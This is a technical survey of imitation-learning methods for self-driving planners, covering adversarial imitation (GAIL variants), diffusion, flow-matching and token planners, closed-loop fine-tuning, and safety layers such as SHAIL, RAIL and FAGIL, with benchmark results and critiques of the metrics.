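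Their remedy, parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), uses one policy network to control many cars during training. Each car acts on its own observations, but all the cars' experience feeds the same update, and one discriminator scores them all. Starting with 100 learners would be chaotic, so training adds ten cars every 200 rounds and uses 100 only in a final phase. The method assumes that all drivers have the same preferences and all vehicles the same capabilities. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true of real traffic.

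Each method was trained three times, and results were averaged over 10,000 runs of up to 20 seconds on a highway with 100 controlled cars. PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded driving than single-vehicle GAIL, and its advantage grew with time. Its cars also collided, braked hard and drove off the road less often.

PS-GAIL has an advantage in the comparison because it trained in the same kind of traffic as the test. The traffic in training should therefore resemble the traffic the car will meet on the road. A car that will drive among people needs to train among human-like drivers, and copies of an imperfect policy may be a poor substitute.

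### Waymo's version for city streets

At Waymo, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues applied adversarial training to driving in dense city traffic in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022). They used 10 million ten-second segments from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The segments total about 27,800 hours, which would imply an average speed of under 4 miles an hour if none of them overlapped. Many therefore probably do overlap, in which case the total overstates the variety in the data. But the researchers kept each vehicle's driving on a given day within a single set, which keeps near-copies of training examples out of the test set.

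The method is a *model-based* form of GAIL. Ordinary GAIL treats the simulator as a black box, so it has to try many actions to find out which ones improve the reward. In Waymo's simulator, the ego vehicle's next state is its current state plus the action, which is a small change in quantities such as position and heading. This formula is differentiable, so software can calculate exactly how a slight change in an action would alter every later state. If D falls five seconds into a run, training can trace the drop to a steering choice made at two seconds and correct it. The updates are therefore much less noisy than in ordinary GAIL.

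The formula doesn't impose physical limits on motion, so it would allow a car to slide sideways. A real vehicle would need a separate controller to carry out the motion, and the paper lists realistic vehicle dynamics as future work.

Waymo also added a cloning loss, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to the expert's recorded actions, and gave the adversarial loss twice as much weight. The cloning loss gives precise guidance in ordinary situations, and the adversarial loss trains the policy to act after it has drifted from the expert's driving. In the tests, the best mixtures gave the adversarial loss more weight, especially on routes the expert had not driven.

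The third addition was a route to the destination, found by searching a lane-level map and given to the policy as a series of points. Without it, the policy has no information about which way to go at a junction. Adding the route raised the success rate of the combined method from 89.84% to 98.22%.

The table gives results for 82,198 test segments in which the car had the same route as the expert. A segment counts as a success if the car follows the route, stays on the road and hits nothing.

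| Driver | Success | Collision | Left the route | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded expert | 98.62% | 0.05% | 1.07% | 0.26% |
| Cloning with route | 94.18% | 4.60% | 0.69% | 0.75% |
| Adversarial with route | 97.45% | 1.20% | 0.74% | 0.77% |
| Adversarial plus cloning with route | 98.22% | 0.77% | 0.69% | 0.37% |

Adversarial training cut the collision rate to about a quarter of that for cloning, and the combined method cut it to a sixth. Bronstein and colleagues found that the advantage over cloning was largest in segments that a separate classifier had rated as hard.

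### What the success rate hides

The best policy achieves 99.6% of the expert's success rate but has about 15 times the expert's collision rate. The success rate counts missed turns and crashes equally as failures. The expert left the planned route more often than the policy did, so in the success rate the policy's better route-following offsets more than half of its extra collisions.

A collision rate of 0.77% per ten-second segment means one collision about every 22 minutes of driving. That is too high to deploy the policy on its own, and Bronstein and colleagues state that any imitation model used for planning needs further safeguards against collisions.

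The figure does not predict real crashes either, because the test used log replay, in which the other cars follow their recorded paths and cannot brake or make way for the policy's car. Those paths left room for the expert, who was there when they were recorded, but they do not adjust for a car that arrives a little earlier. The policy tended to arrive earlier, covering about 5% more distance along the route than the expert, so some of its collisions would probably not have happened among drivers who could respond.

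The expert's rate of 0.05% would mean a collision about every five and a half hours, which is implausible for a professionally operated fleet. The simulator approximates each vehicle as a box and records a collision whenever two boxes overlap, so a close pass or a tracking error can count as a crash. At least some of the 0.05% is therefore noise. Subtracting the full 0.05% from the policy's rate would still leave a collision about every 23 minutes, so noise at that level can't explain the gap between the policy and the expert, but it does make the ratio of 15 unreliable. Within the published error margins, the ratio could be from about 10 to 28.

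On 18,593 segments where the map offered more than one route, the policies did worse when asked to follow a different route from the expert's. The combined method's success rate fell from 97.05% on the expert's routes to 89.65% on the new ones, and its collision rate rose from 0.67% to 4.41%. The success rate of cloning with a route fell further, from 92.22% to 80.34%, with collisions in 11.09% of segments on the new routes.

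Replay exaggerates this drop, since a car turning right may need a gap that no recorded driver had reason to leave. Collisions were less frequent in a smaller test where nearby cars could react. But some of the drop comes from how the policy learned. Policies given no route still followed the expert's route in most of these segments, apparently by using clues from the surrounding traffic. A policy tested only on the expert's routes can use the same clues, which makes it look better at following directions than it is.

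These measures cover collisions, route-following, staying on the road and progress, but none of them directly tests whether a policy drives like a human. A policy could score well on all of them and still steer in a way that no passenger would tolerate.

### How training fails

The policy and the discriminator learn at the same time, and training stalls if either gets too far ahead. If the discriminator separates human driving from the policy's almost perfectly, D might be 0.001 for one of the policy's actions and 0.002 for a better one. Under −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.001 and 0.002, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Under log D − log(1 − D), they are −6.91 and −6.21, which is still a clear difference.

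Bhattacharyya and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the probability with an unbounded score based on the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. They also kept the policy's driving from the last three rounds in the discriminator's training data, so that the discriminator would not adapt only to the latest policy. A discriminator with memory caused another problem by giving large negative scores at the start of a run, when the simulated car still closely resembled a real driver.

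A discriminator that is too weak causes the opposite problem. Its output D settles near 0.5 for everything, as it would if the policy matched the human drivers. If speeds, gaps or collision rates still differ clearly from those of the human drivers, a D near 0.5 is a sign that the discriminator is too weak. It can't penalise differences that don't show up in its inputs.

The reward curve is a poor guide to how well the policy drives. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that reward becomes harder to earn as the discriminator improves, so reward may fall even as the driving improves. Developers therefore have to choose among saved versions of the policy using measures that don't depend on the discriminator, such as collisions and distance from the recorded path.

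Adversarial training can also reduce the variety of driving styles a policy reproduces. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a simulated oval track with four types of driver (aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating). A GAIL policy that took over from one of these drivers kept to that driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average style. Comparing the spread of speeds and gaps will reveal this loss, but average position errors may not. A version that inferred the driver's style from the seconds before the takeover stayed closer to the original driver over 30-second runs. The demonstrations came from rule-based programs with four fixed settings, and real drivers' styles are less distinct.

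The jerky control in the highway study shows up in the acceleration and turn rate. It isn't inevitable, since the adversarial policy in the roundabout experiment had nearly human accelerations, although it had no steering to control. Kuefler and colleagues suggested penalising the oscillations directly, and the Stanford group later added penalties for collisions, hard braking and leaving the road.

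The incentive to crash also persists in recent work. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is usually negative because the discriminator usually recognizes simulated driving. Without a correction, the simulated cars therefore learn to end the run as soon as possible by crashing or leaving the road. An earlier version of the method added a constant of 5 to every reward to make survival worthwhile. But a stronger discriminator lowers the rewards, so the same constant discourages crashes less and the policy can become less safe.

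Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the constant throughout training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. If the average is −4 and the target is 9, they add 13. Applying this to an earlier model cut collisions on the INTERACTION dataset from 1.38% to 0.70% of ten-second runs.

Choosing the target also involves a conflict between safety and human-likeness. Raising the target reduced crashes, and at first it also brought the cars closer to the recorded human paths, because a car that stays on the road can keep following the human. Beyond a certain point, the cars moved further from those paths as survival came to outweigh imitation. That point was about 9 on one dataset, while the researchers chose a target of 33 for the other, so a target tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

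### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial losses remain useful for simulating other road users. Konstantinidis and colleagues report that when their adversarially trained policy controlled every car, collisions occurred in 0.38% of ten-second runs on the INTERACTION dataset, compared with 13.98% for cloning with the same type of network. Its cars finished an average of 8.34 metres from the human driver's final position, compared with 10.28 metres for cloning. The policy also performed better in unfamiliar places. After training on a different dataset, mostly from Germany, it collided in 0.51% of runs on INTERACTION, while cloning collided in 19.69%.

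Training against the discriminator took about 50 hours on a high-end processor, compared with 40 minutes for cloning. A collision rate of 0.38% still means each car collides about once every 44 minutes. That may be tolerable in simulated traffic, where a developer can discard the run, but not in a real car.

Researchers working on imitation learning in general are still trying to make the method more stable. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better formulas for turning D into a reward. *FM-IRL* (2025) adds a component that constrains the policy's updates. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) combines the discriminator's reward with a second signal that pulls the policy's actions towards those of a teacher model. Waymo's cloning loss similarly pulled the policy's actions towards those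 of recorded drivers.

Some recent work still trains the ego vehicle's policy in simulation, but without a discriminator. *DriveMLP* (2026) notes that newer combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning calculate a reward directly from the demonstrations, so they don't need to train a second network against the policy. Its small planner, trained by standard reinforcement learning in log replay, handles disturbances to its actions much better than leading planners trained by open-loop imitation. This supports the view that much of GAIL's advantage over cloning comes from practice in simulation, which other methods can also provide.

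*RAD-2* (2026) uses "discriminator" in a second sense, for a network that learns from the outcomes of simulated driving, including collisions and progress, rather than by comparing the policy with an expert. A high score from this network predicts that the car will drive safely and efficiently, but it is not evidence that the car drives like a person.

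## Training a policy to generate whole trajectories

Adversarial training lets a policy practice in simulation, but it needs many runs, and training against a discriminator is unstable. Many recent planners instead learn the distribution of recorded human trajectories directly. They sample a plan several seconds long, drive the first part, then sample again.

### The averaging problem

Suppose a bollard stands in the middle of a wide road. Half of the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to its left and half pass 1.5 metres to its right. If a model predicts a single sideways position p and training minimises the squared error, the average error is

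½(p − 1.5)² + ½(p + 1.5)² = p² + 2.25

This error is smallest at p = 0, where the bollard stands. Hitting the bollard gives an error of 2.25, while copying either group of drivers gives 4.5. More data will not help, because the average would still be at the bollard. A cloned policy that outputs one bell curve has the same problem, since the curve peaks at the average.

In *RAPiD*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) warn of the same failure when a driver could merge left, yield or continue ahead. A generative model can instead sample one of these options, as at the roundabout.

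### How a diffusion planner works

Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, built a planner of this kind, Diffusion Planner. It works as follows:

1. **Add noise.** Take a recorded trajectory x₀ and mix it with random noise ε drawn from a standard bell curve: xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε. The noise level t runs from 0 to 1. As t rises, σₜ grows and αₜ = √(1 − σₜ²) shrinks, until almost nothing of the trajectory remains.
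2. **Train a network to remove it.** The network μ receives the noised trajectory, the noise level and the scene C, which includes the lanes, the route and nearby vehicles. Training minimises the average of ‖μ(xₜ, t, C) − x₀‖².
3. **Sample a plan.** Start from pure noise, use the network to estimate the clean trajectory, move part of the way towards that estimate, and repeat at a lower noise level. Diffusion Planner takes ten such steps.

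The training loss is again a squared error, but averaging is less of a problem because the network also receives the noised trajectory, which contains evidence about which side the driver chose. In the bollard example, the best estimate of the driver's position is 1.5 × tanh(1.5αₜxₜ / σₜ²). The table shows this estimate when the noised position is 0.5 metres to the right.

| Noise σₜ | Remaining signal αₜ | Best estimate of the driver's position |
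|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.11 m to the right |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.91 m to the right |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.40 m to the right |

At high noise, the estimated trajectory runs close to the bollard, but the sampler moves only a little towards that estimate. As the noise falls, an estimate slightly to the right shifts until it clearly passes the bollard on the right. Other random starting points lead to trajectories that pass on the left, so a well-trained model passes on each side about half the time.

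### Flow matching and motion tokens

*Flow matching* trains a network to predict a velocity that carries noise towards a trajectory. A common version mixes noise ε and a trajectory x₀ along a straight line, xₛ = (1 − s)ε + sx₀, and trains the network to predict x₀ − ε. To plan, the sampler starts from noise at s = 0 and follows the predicted velocity until s = 1. Straight training paths can allow accurate sampling in fewer steps, although the learned paths still bend when the same noise could lead to several manoeuvres.

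*ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) retrained Diffusion Planner and a flow-based planner, FlowDrive, under the same conditions. Across six nuPlan tests, FlowDrive averaged 84.31 out of 100 and Diffusion Planner 81.60. Their computing times were similar, at 47.9 and 50.7 milliseconds respectively. The comparison is between two complete planners, so it does not isolate the effect of flow matching.

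Token models build a trajectory from short movements, called tokens, one at a time. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) uses SMART, a model with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each lasting half a second. The model gives every token a probability, samples one, updates the scene and predicts the next. Training raises the probability of the token that matches the recording. At the bollard, the model can give half the probability to tokens that lead left and half to tokens that lead right. It can also react to other vehicles between tokens, but it can only make movements in its vocabulary.

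### Diffusion Planner on nuPlan

Diffusion Planner generates the ego vehicle's plan together with the motion of its ten nearest neighbours. Each sample covers eight seconds at ten points a second, with a position and heading for every vehicle. Generating the trajectories together lets the plan reflect interactions, such as a car behind slowing down as the ego vehicle merges. But the real driver behind may not slow down, so a sample can be too optimistic even when its trajectories are consistent with each other.

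Zheng and colleagues trained the planner on a million nuPlan scenes. They tested it in log replay and with reactive agents. They also added an existing rule-based module that shifts the planned trajectory in several ways and chooses the version with the best score. The table gives nuPlan's combined score, which includes collisions, progress and comfort.

| Driver | Standard scenes, log replay | Standard scenes, reactive | Hard scenes, log replay | Hard scenes, reactive |
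|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 93.53 | 80.32 | 85.96 | 68.80 |
| Rule-based planner (PDM-Closed) | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 | 75.19 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 75.99 | 69.22 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based correction | 94.26 | 92.90 | 78.87 | 82.00 |

In standard scenes with reactive traffic, the correction added 10.1 points, which put the planner only 0.8 points above the rule-based one. The learned plans were most useful in hard scenes, where the rules alone did poorly. There, the corrected planner beat the rule-based one by 6.8 points in reactive traffic and 13.8 in log replay.

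The corrected planner scored higher than the recorded human in every column except hard scenes in log replay, and Zheng and colleagues describe its scores as surpassing human performance. With reactive agents, however, the recorded human path cannot respond when the other cars behave differently. A higher score also does not show that the planner drives like a human, because the formula can reward driving that few people would choose.

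Two training choices had a large effect. The researchers withheld the car's current speed, acceleration and turning rate from the network, because a policy can use them as a shortcut, as earlier planners did. Adding them back lowered the score on a third set of scenes from 89.19 to 78.65. They also moved the car slightly off its recorded state during training and calculated a smooth two-second return to the human path, much as ChauffeurNet did. Without these disturbances, the score fell to 76.53.

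Zheng and colleagues also collected 200 hours of driving from a small delivery vehicle that often uses bicycle lanes. After training on these data, Diffusion Planner scored 92.08, compared with 80.95 for the rule-based planner. PlanTF, a learned planner without diffusion, came close with 90.89. Adding rule-based correction to another learned planner lowered its score from 87.77 to 83.49, so rules developed for one benchmark may not suit a different vehicle.

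Diffusion Planner has trouble with large sideways movements, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a shortage of lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres in the logs. The interPlan benchmark contains 80 scenes of situations such as roadworks, crashed vehicles and dense traffic. Reddy and colleagues report that Diffusion Planner scored 29 points on it and the rule-based planner scored 42. Diffusion Planner did better at overtaking, with 25 points to 9, but both scored zero at accident sites.

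### Guiding the samples

*Guidance* changes the plans that a trained diffusion model produces without retraining it. The developer writes a cost E that is high for undesirable trajectories. If q(x) is the probability of trajectory x under the original model, guidance aims for a new distribution

p(x) ∝ q(x) × e^(−λE(x))

where λ sets the strength. At each denoising step, the sampler calculates the cost of the network's current estimate of the clean trajectory. It then finds the small change in the noised trajectory that would reduce this cost fastest, and adds it to the usual denoising step.

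Zheng and colleagues used four costs:

- The collision cost rises as the ego vehicle gets closer to the predicted position of another vehicle.
- The speed cost depends on how far the average planned speed lies outside a target range.
- The comfort cost penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, above a set limit.
- The road cost measures how far the car strays outside the drivable area.

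A cost that solves one problem can create another. In one simulated scene, collision guidance alone made the car leave the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. With the road cost added, the car avoided the vehicle and stayed on the road.

Guidance makes collisions less probable under the model but does not rule them out. The collision cost relies on predicted positions, so it cannot detect a conflict with a cyclist the perception system missed or a driver who brakes unexpectedly. In a joint model, the sampler might lower the cost by moving the predicted neighbour out of the way, unless the developer allows only the ego plan to change. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated guidance in individual scenes rather than through a collision rate across the benchmark, and they say their cost formulas may not be the best.

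Strong guidance makes driving less human-like. Suppose 90% of drivers leave one metre when passing a parked car and 10% leave two metres, and the narrower gap has a cost 1 higher. Without guidance, 10% of samples leave the wider gap. The share rises to 23% at λ = 1, 69% at λ = 3 and 94% at λ = 5. This may make the policy safer, but at λ = 5 it almost always leaves a gap that only one driver in ten left. The sampler only approximates this formula, so strong guidance can also produce movements that no driver made.

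Developers can make a similar adjustment by sampling several plans and changing how a scoring function ranks them. When *FlowR2A* (2026) gave more weight to time to collision, the planner's score on that measure rose from 96.0 to 97.1, while its progress score fell from 90.1 to 88.0.

### Fewer sampling steps

A diffusion planner runs its network several times for every plan while the car keeps moving. *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay by adding a standard diffusion model to Transfuser, a planner that uses cameras and a laser scanner. Running 20 denoising steps slowed the system from 60 frames a second to 7.

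The standard diffusion model also lost most of the variety in trajectories that it should have preserved. Twenty different noise samples led to nearly the same trajectory, with a diversity score of 11% on a scale where identical trajectories score zero.

DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical trajectories, or *anchors*, found by grouping similar human trajectories. It adds a small amount of noise to each anchor, then removes the noise in two steps. Diversity rose to 74%, and the system ran at 45 frames a second. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving, its combined score was 88.1 out of 100, compared with 84.6 for the standard diffusion model and 84.0 for the original Transfuser. Most of the improvement over Transfuser came from measures other than collision avoidance. The score for staying in the drivable area rose from 92.8 to 96.2, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions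 rose from 97.7 to 98.2.

Anchors keep the trajectories varied but don't ensure that they are all good. DiffusionDrive's training corrects only the trajectory that starts from the anchor nearest to what the human did. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) reports that this leaves poor trajectories among the good ones, and uses reinforcement learning to suppress them. *MOJITO* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 88.9 on NAVSIM without anchors, but it also uses a newer pretrained image network, so the result doesn't show whether anchors would have helped.

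Cheng and colleagues point out that NAVSIM simulates the planned trajectory without feedback from the surroundings. A high NAVSIM score may therefore not carry over to closed-loop driving. *FIRE-Drive* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricted the starting points to drivable places within the car's reach. Its planner scored 91.5 on NAVSIM but completed only 42.73% of 220 closed-loop routes in another benchmark, Bench2Drive. The benchmarks differ in both method and difficulty, so the gap does not measure compounding error alone.

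RAPiD reduces sampling time by training a second network to reproduce Diffusion Planner's output with only two sampling steps. It generates 32 plans at once, and a *critic*, a network trained to predict a rule-based driving score, chooses one of them. Reddy and colleagues report that the time from input to plan fell from 100.91 to 18.41 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.1 metres in the time saved. The advantage may be smaller on other systems, since Pei and colleagues measured 50.7 milliseconds for Diffusion Planner on similar hardware.

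RAPiD scored slightly higher than Diffusion Planner in log replay and slightly lower with reactive agents (82.13 compared with 82.80 in standard scenes, and 67.34 compared with 69.22 in hard scenes). Using the critic to choose among 32 plans recovered much of the score lost with the faster sampler. Choosing one of the plans at random instead gave 79.15 in the standard scenes, about the same as generating a single plan. With only one denoising step, the score fell to 78.00, and the share of runs without an at-fault collision fell from 95.5% to 89.0%.

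### From the sampled plans to the executed one

Generating a good plan helps only if the car executes it. Pei and colleagues call the difference in quality between the best available plan and the one the car drives the *sample-to-execution gap*. To measure it, they copied the simulator's state and drove every candidate plan from it for eight seconds.

The researchers first improved the plan generator but kept a selector that had learned to prefer human-like plans. The score of the best available plan rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the score of the selected plan fell from 89.82 to 89.64, so the gap between them widened from 0.51 to 1.72 points. The fall was small but occurred in all five training runs.

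The ExecDiffuser planner trains its generator and selector on the same criteria, including collision risk, progress, comfort, staying on the road and closeness to the human path. The selector also takes the previous plan into account. Without this, a planner might sample a path to the left of a bollard at one moment and to the right at the next. With the generator held fixed, the imitation-based selector found the best plan 56.4% of the time. A fixed formula raised this to 68.9% and ExecDiffuser's selector to 86.6%, which reduced the gap from 2.50 to 0.62 points.

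ExecDiffuser averaged 85.62 across the six nuPlan tests, 4.0 points more than Diffusion Planner and 1.3 more than FlowDrive. Planning took 59.5 milliseconds. The system still depends on predictions of other vehicles. Its safety check also accepted unsafe plans more often where something blocked the view, with a rate of 5.14% at junctions with hidden traffic compared with 2.70% overall.

Selection can affect human-likeness as much as guidance does. A model may generate trajectories in the same proportions as human drivers, but the car won't drive in those proportions if a selector always chooses the trajectory with the highest score. Making sampling less random, as Diffusion Planner does to produce steadier plans, also changes the proportions. To know how human-like the car is, developers therefore need to measure its driving after selection and correction.

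### Training after the policy has left the recorded path

Most of these planners learn from recorded states, so they are still exposed to covariate shift. Closed-loop training would help, but camera-based policies then need new images rendered at every simulated step. *OPTED* (2026) says closed-loop training is computationally demanding because of this rendering and the large number of steps that reinforcement learning requires. According to *RoG-DAgger* (2026), end-to-end driving models still train mainly on fixed datasets.

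Even when a policy plans eight seconds ahead, an early mistake changes the starting point of the next plan, because the car drives only the first part of each plan before it replans. Pei and colleagues let different selectors drive for four seconds and then gave control to the same planner. The planner recovered from a common set of difficult situations in 75.4% of cases after the imitation-based selector had driven and in 85.9% after ExecDiffuser's selector had.

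Disturbing the recorded states, as Diffusion Planner's training does, covers some of these situations. But the designer chooses the disturbances, and they may differ from the errors the policy makes. *Closed-loop fine-tuning* instead collects states from the policy's own driving. Finding a correct action for each of these states is difficult. For example, if the policy goes straight at a junction where the human turned left, the recording is no longer a sensible target.

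Zhang and colleagues developed a method for token models, CAT-K, that avoids this mismatch:

1. Train the model on recordings in the usual way.
2. Start a rollout and list the K tokens that the model considers most probable, for example 32 of the 2,048.
3. Choose the one that brings the vehicle closest to its recorded next position, and continue from there.
4. At each state along the way, train the model to predict whichever token in the whole vocabulary leads back closest to the recording.

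The rollout contains the model's own small errors but follows the same manoeuvre as the human. It always follows the model's most likely token if K is 1, and stays as close to the recording as the tokens allow if K covers the whole vocabulary.

On a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, CAT-K fine-tuning raised the realism score of a model with 7 million parameters from 0.7591 to 0.7702, above the 0.7614 of a related model with 102 million parameters. But Zhang and colleagues reached 0.7671 by carefully tuning the small model without CAT-K, so CAT-K may account for only 0.0031 of the improvement.

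They also tested a separate policy for the ego vehicle, which chooses among 16 possible movements at each step. Fine-tuning reduced its collision rate from 5.68% to 4.22% and its off-road rate from 0.53% to 0.35%. The test had only 880 scenes, so the differences amount to about a dozen collisions and one or two departures from the road. Each run lasted eight seconds, so the fine-tuned policy still collided about once every three minutes of driving.

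When the researchers let this policy follow its most probable movement during fine-tuning, the averaging problem returned, because training pulled different manoeuvres towards the same recorded path. On average, this version stayed closer to the human path than any other version tested, at 1.18 metres compared with 1.31 for CAT-K. But it left the road in 1.38% of runs, about four times as often as with CAT-K.

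*UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that training on closed-loop states matters for continuous models too. With this training, its continuous models matched or exceeded token models on the same benchmark. Models that predict far ahead needed an extra correction to keep them from learning shortcuts from the modified data. This problem is relevant to planners that generate eight-second trajectories at once.

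Developers can also train a camera-based policy on its own mistakes if they can render what the camera would see after them. *Lao Siji* (2026) did this with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in 3D reconstructions of recorded scenes. In closed-loop simulation, the original model's plans gradually slowed towards a stop. In five rounds of training, the researchers collected the states that each version of the policy reached before its first serious error. For some of these states they supplied a corrective trajectory, and for others only a penalty for getting too close to obstacles.

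### When to choose generation over adversarial training

A diffusion, flow-matching or token model is usually the better starting point when a developer has a large, varied set of logs and the scenes offer several reasonable manoeuvres. The developer can train it without a simulator or a discriminator. A diffusion or flow model also produces a complete trajectory that other software can check, and guidance can change the model's behaviour after training.

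Adversarial training is more attractive when demonstrations are few, simulation is realistic and takes little compute, and the main problem is that errors build up over long runs. It may also suit simulated traffic, where Konstantinidis and colleagues achieved much lower collision rates with it than with cloning. Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical, and attribute the weak results of adversarial methods on Waymo's traffic benchmark to a loss of variety. Because the studies use different tests, we can't tell from them which method is better for an ego vehicle.

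Closed-loop fine-tuning is the obvious next step for a generative policy that predicts recorded driving well but drifts in simulation. It keeps the original model and the supervised loss, and it avoids balancing a policy against a discriminator. However, CAT-K trains only on states fairly close to the recording. To learn to recover from larger errors, a policy needs to train on a wider range of simulated states, with some way to judge what it should do in them.

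## Adding a safety layer to an imitating policy

Training on a policy's own rollouts reduces collisions, but the policies described so far still crashed more than once an hour in simulation. Developers therefore often add a *safety layer*, a component that removes or alters dangerous actions before the car takes them. It can operate during training, while the finished policy drives, or both.

### How SHAIL chooses what to do

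SHAIL, the method from the roundabout example, splits driving into two levels. A learned policy picks an *option*, which is a fixed low-level controller with a target such as "reach 5 m/s in two seconds". The controller then holds the constant acceleration needed to meet the target, which is 1 m/s² if the car starts at 3 m/s.

The logs contain accelerations but don't record which option a driver intended. Jamgochian and colleagues therefore apply the discriminator to the low-level motion, as in plain GAIL, which requires no option labels. The reward for choosing an option is the discounted sum of the rewards collected while its controller is running, so an option earns a high reward if it produces human-like motion.

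The safety layer acts when the policy chooses. Let w(o) be the learned weight of option o in the current state and p(o) the predicted probability that the option is safe. The policy then chooses o with probability

P(o) = p(o) × w(o) / (the sum of p × w over all options)

Suppose accelerating, holding speed and braking hard have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the safety check predicts that accelerating would cause a collision. Then p is 0 for accelerating and 1 for the other two, so the products are 0, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum of 0.4 gives probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The policy can no longer accelerate, but holding speed is still three times as likely as braking hard.

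The formula also accepts probabilities between 0 and 1, which give weaker protection. If accelerating had a 20% chance of being safe, the policy would still choose it 23% of the time. The roundabout experiment used a yes-or-no check, so this problem did not arise.

The check continues while a controller drives. If the option stops being safe, it ends early and the policy chooses again.

Jamgochian and colleagues always allow the hardest braking option, because if the check ruled out all three options, the formula would divide zero by zero and the car would have no instruction. This doesn't make braking safe. If every option leads to a predicted collision, the policy brakes hard, even when the car is already in another vehicle's path and would do better to drive clear.

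The check simply predicts whether the option would hit another vehicle if all the others kept their current velocity. Consider a car travelling at 5 m/s, 20 metres from the point where its path crosses the ego vehicle's. At constant velocity, it would arrive in 4 seconds. If its driver accelerates at 2 m/s², it arrives in 2.6 seconds, and a gap that passed the check may have closed.

### What happened at the roundabout

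The roundabout data came from five recordings. In the first test, the researchers trained and tested the policies on the same recording. In the second, they trained on four recordings and tested on the fifth. They trained each learned model five times. A run succeeds if it does not end in a collision. A divergence of zero means the policy's accelerations have the same distribution as those of human drivers.

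| Policy | Success, seen recording | Success, unseen recording | Divergence, seen | Divergence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based car-following | 66.2% | 56.3% | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Behaviour cloning | 45.3% | 40.4% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| GAIL | 68.3% | 51.6% | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| SHAIL without its safety layer | 53.0% | 39.9% | 0.333 | 0.328 |
| SHAIL | 77.7% | 64.4% | 0.312 | 0.300 |

Without the safety layer, choosing among fixed controllers made driving more dangerous. SHAIL's success rate was 15 percentage points below GAIL's on the seen recording and 12 points below on the unseen one, because the policy committed to an acceleration and could not react until the option ended. Adding the layer raised success by about 25 points in both tests. But the version without the layer also could not end options early, so the comparison does not separate the effect of rejecting dangerous options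 from the effect of ending them early.

SHAIL collided less often than GAIL, but its accelerations were much less human-like. Jamgochian and colleagues attribute this to their crude controllers, and the table supports that explanation. Accelerations diverged slightly more from human driving without the safety layer, so rejecting dangerous options did not cause the problem. Smoother controllers might make SHAIL more human-like without weakening the safety check, but the researchers did not test any.

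SHAIL still collided in 22.3% of runs on the seen recording and 35.6% on the unseen one. Log replay probably explains few of these collisions, since the other cars could brake to avoid causing a crash. The constant-velocity assumption is a more likely cause. Both tests used the same roundabout, so the results do not show how SHAIL would perform on a different layout.

### Penalising dangerous driving during training

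Reward-augmented imitation learning (RAIL) leaves every action available but makes dangerous ones costly during training. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used it in their highway simulation with many controlled cars. They subtracted a penalty from the discriminator's reward:

- R for colliding with another vehicle
- R for leaving the road by at least 10 centimetres
- R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s²

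If several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts. A smoothed version of a penalty begins before the event it penalises, which makes it easier for the policy to learn which actions lead to it. The braking penalty rises steadily from zero at 2 m/s² to R/2 at 3 m/s², so braking at 2.5 m/s² incurs a penalty of R/4. The off-road penalty begins half a metre from the edge of the road.

Policies trained with penalties collided, braked hard and left the road less often than those trained with PS-GAIL alone. They also matched the recorded human driving more closely.

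RAIL does not guarantee safety. The policy maximises the combined reward, so it will incur a penalty if the discriminator's reward for the same driving outweighs it. Its safety depends on the designer's choice of R and on whether the policy encountered the relevant dangers in simulation.

The penalties can also conflict. A crash that ends the run incurs a penalty of R once, while three steps of hard braking incur a total of 1.5R. Unless the reward lost by ending the run early makes up the difference, the policy will learn to avoid the emergency stop that would have prevented the crash.

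### Restricting the policy to provably safe actions

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, impose a strict limit on the policy's actions. Their method, FAGIL, treats an action as safe only if the car would still have a way to avoid a collision afterwards, whatever the other vehicles did within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration. The available escape manoeuvres are emergency braking and simple swerves. At each step, FAGIL works as follows:

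1. The policy proposes a forward and a sideways acceleration.
2. The software divides all possible actions into a grid of boxes and tests sample actions from each box against the worst movements the other vehicles could make.
3. It calculates whether the result holds for the whole box. Suppose a tested action leaves at least 0.8 metres of clearance, and changing the action by 1 m/s² can reduce the clearance by at most 2 metres. Every action within 0.4 m/s² of the tested one is then safe too.
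4. If the proposed action is in a safe box, the car carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the layer moves it into the nearest safe box.
5. If no box is entirely safe, the car follows the escape manoeuvre saved from the previous step.

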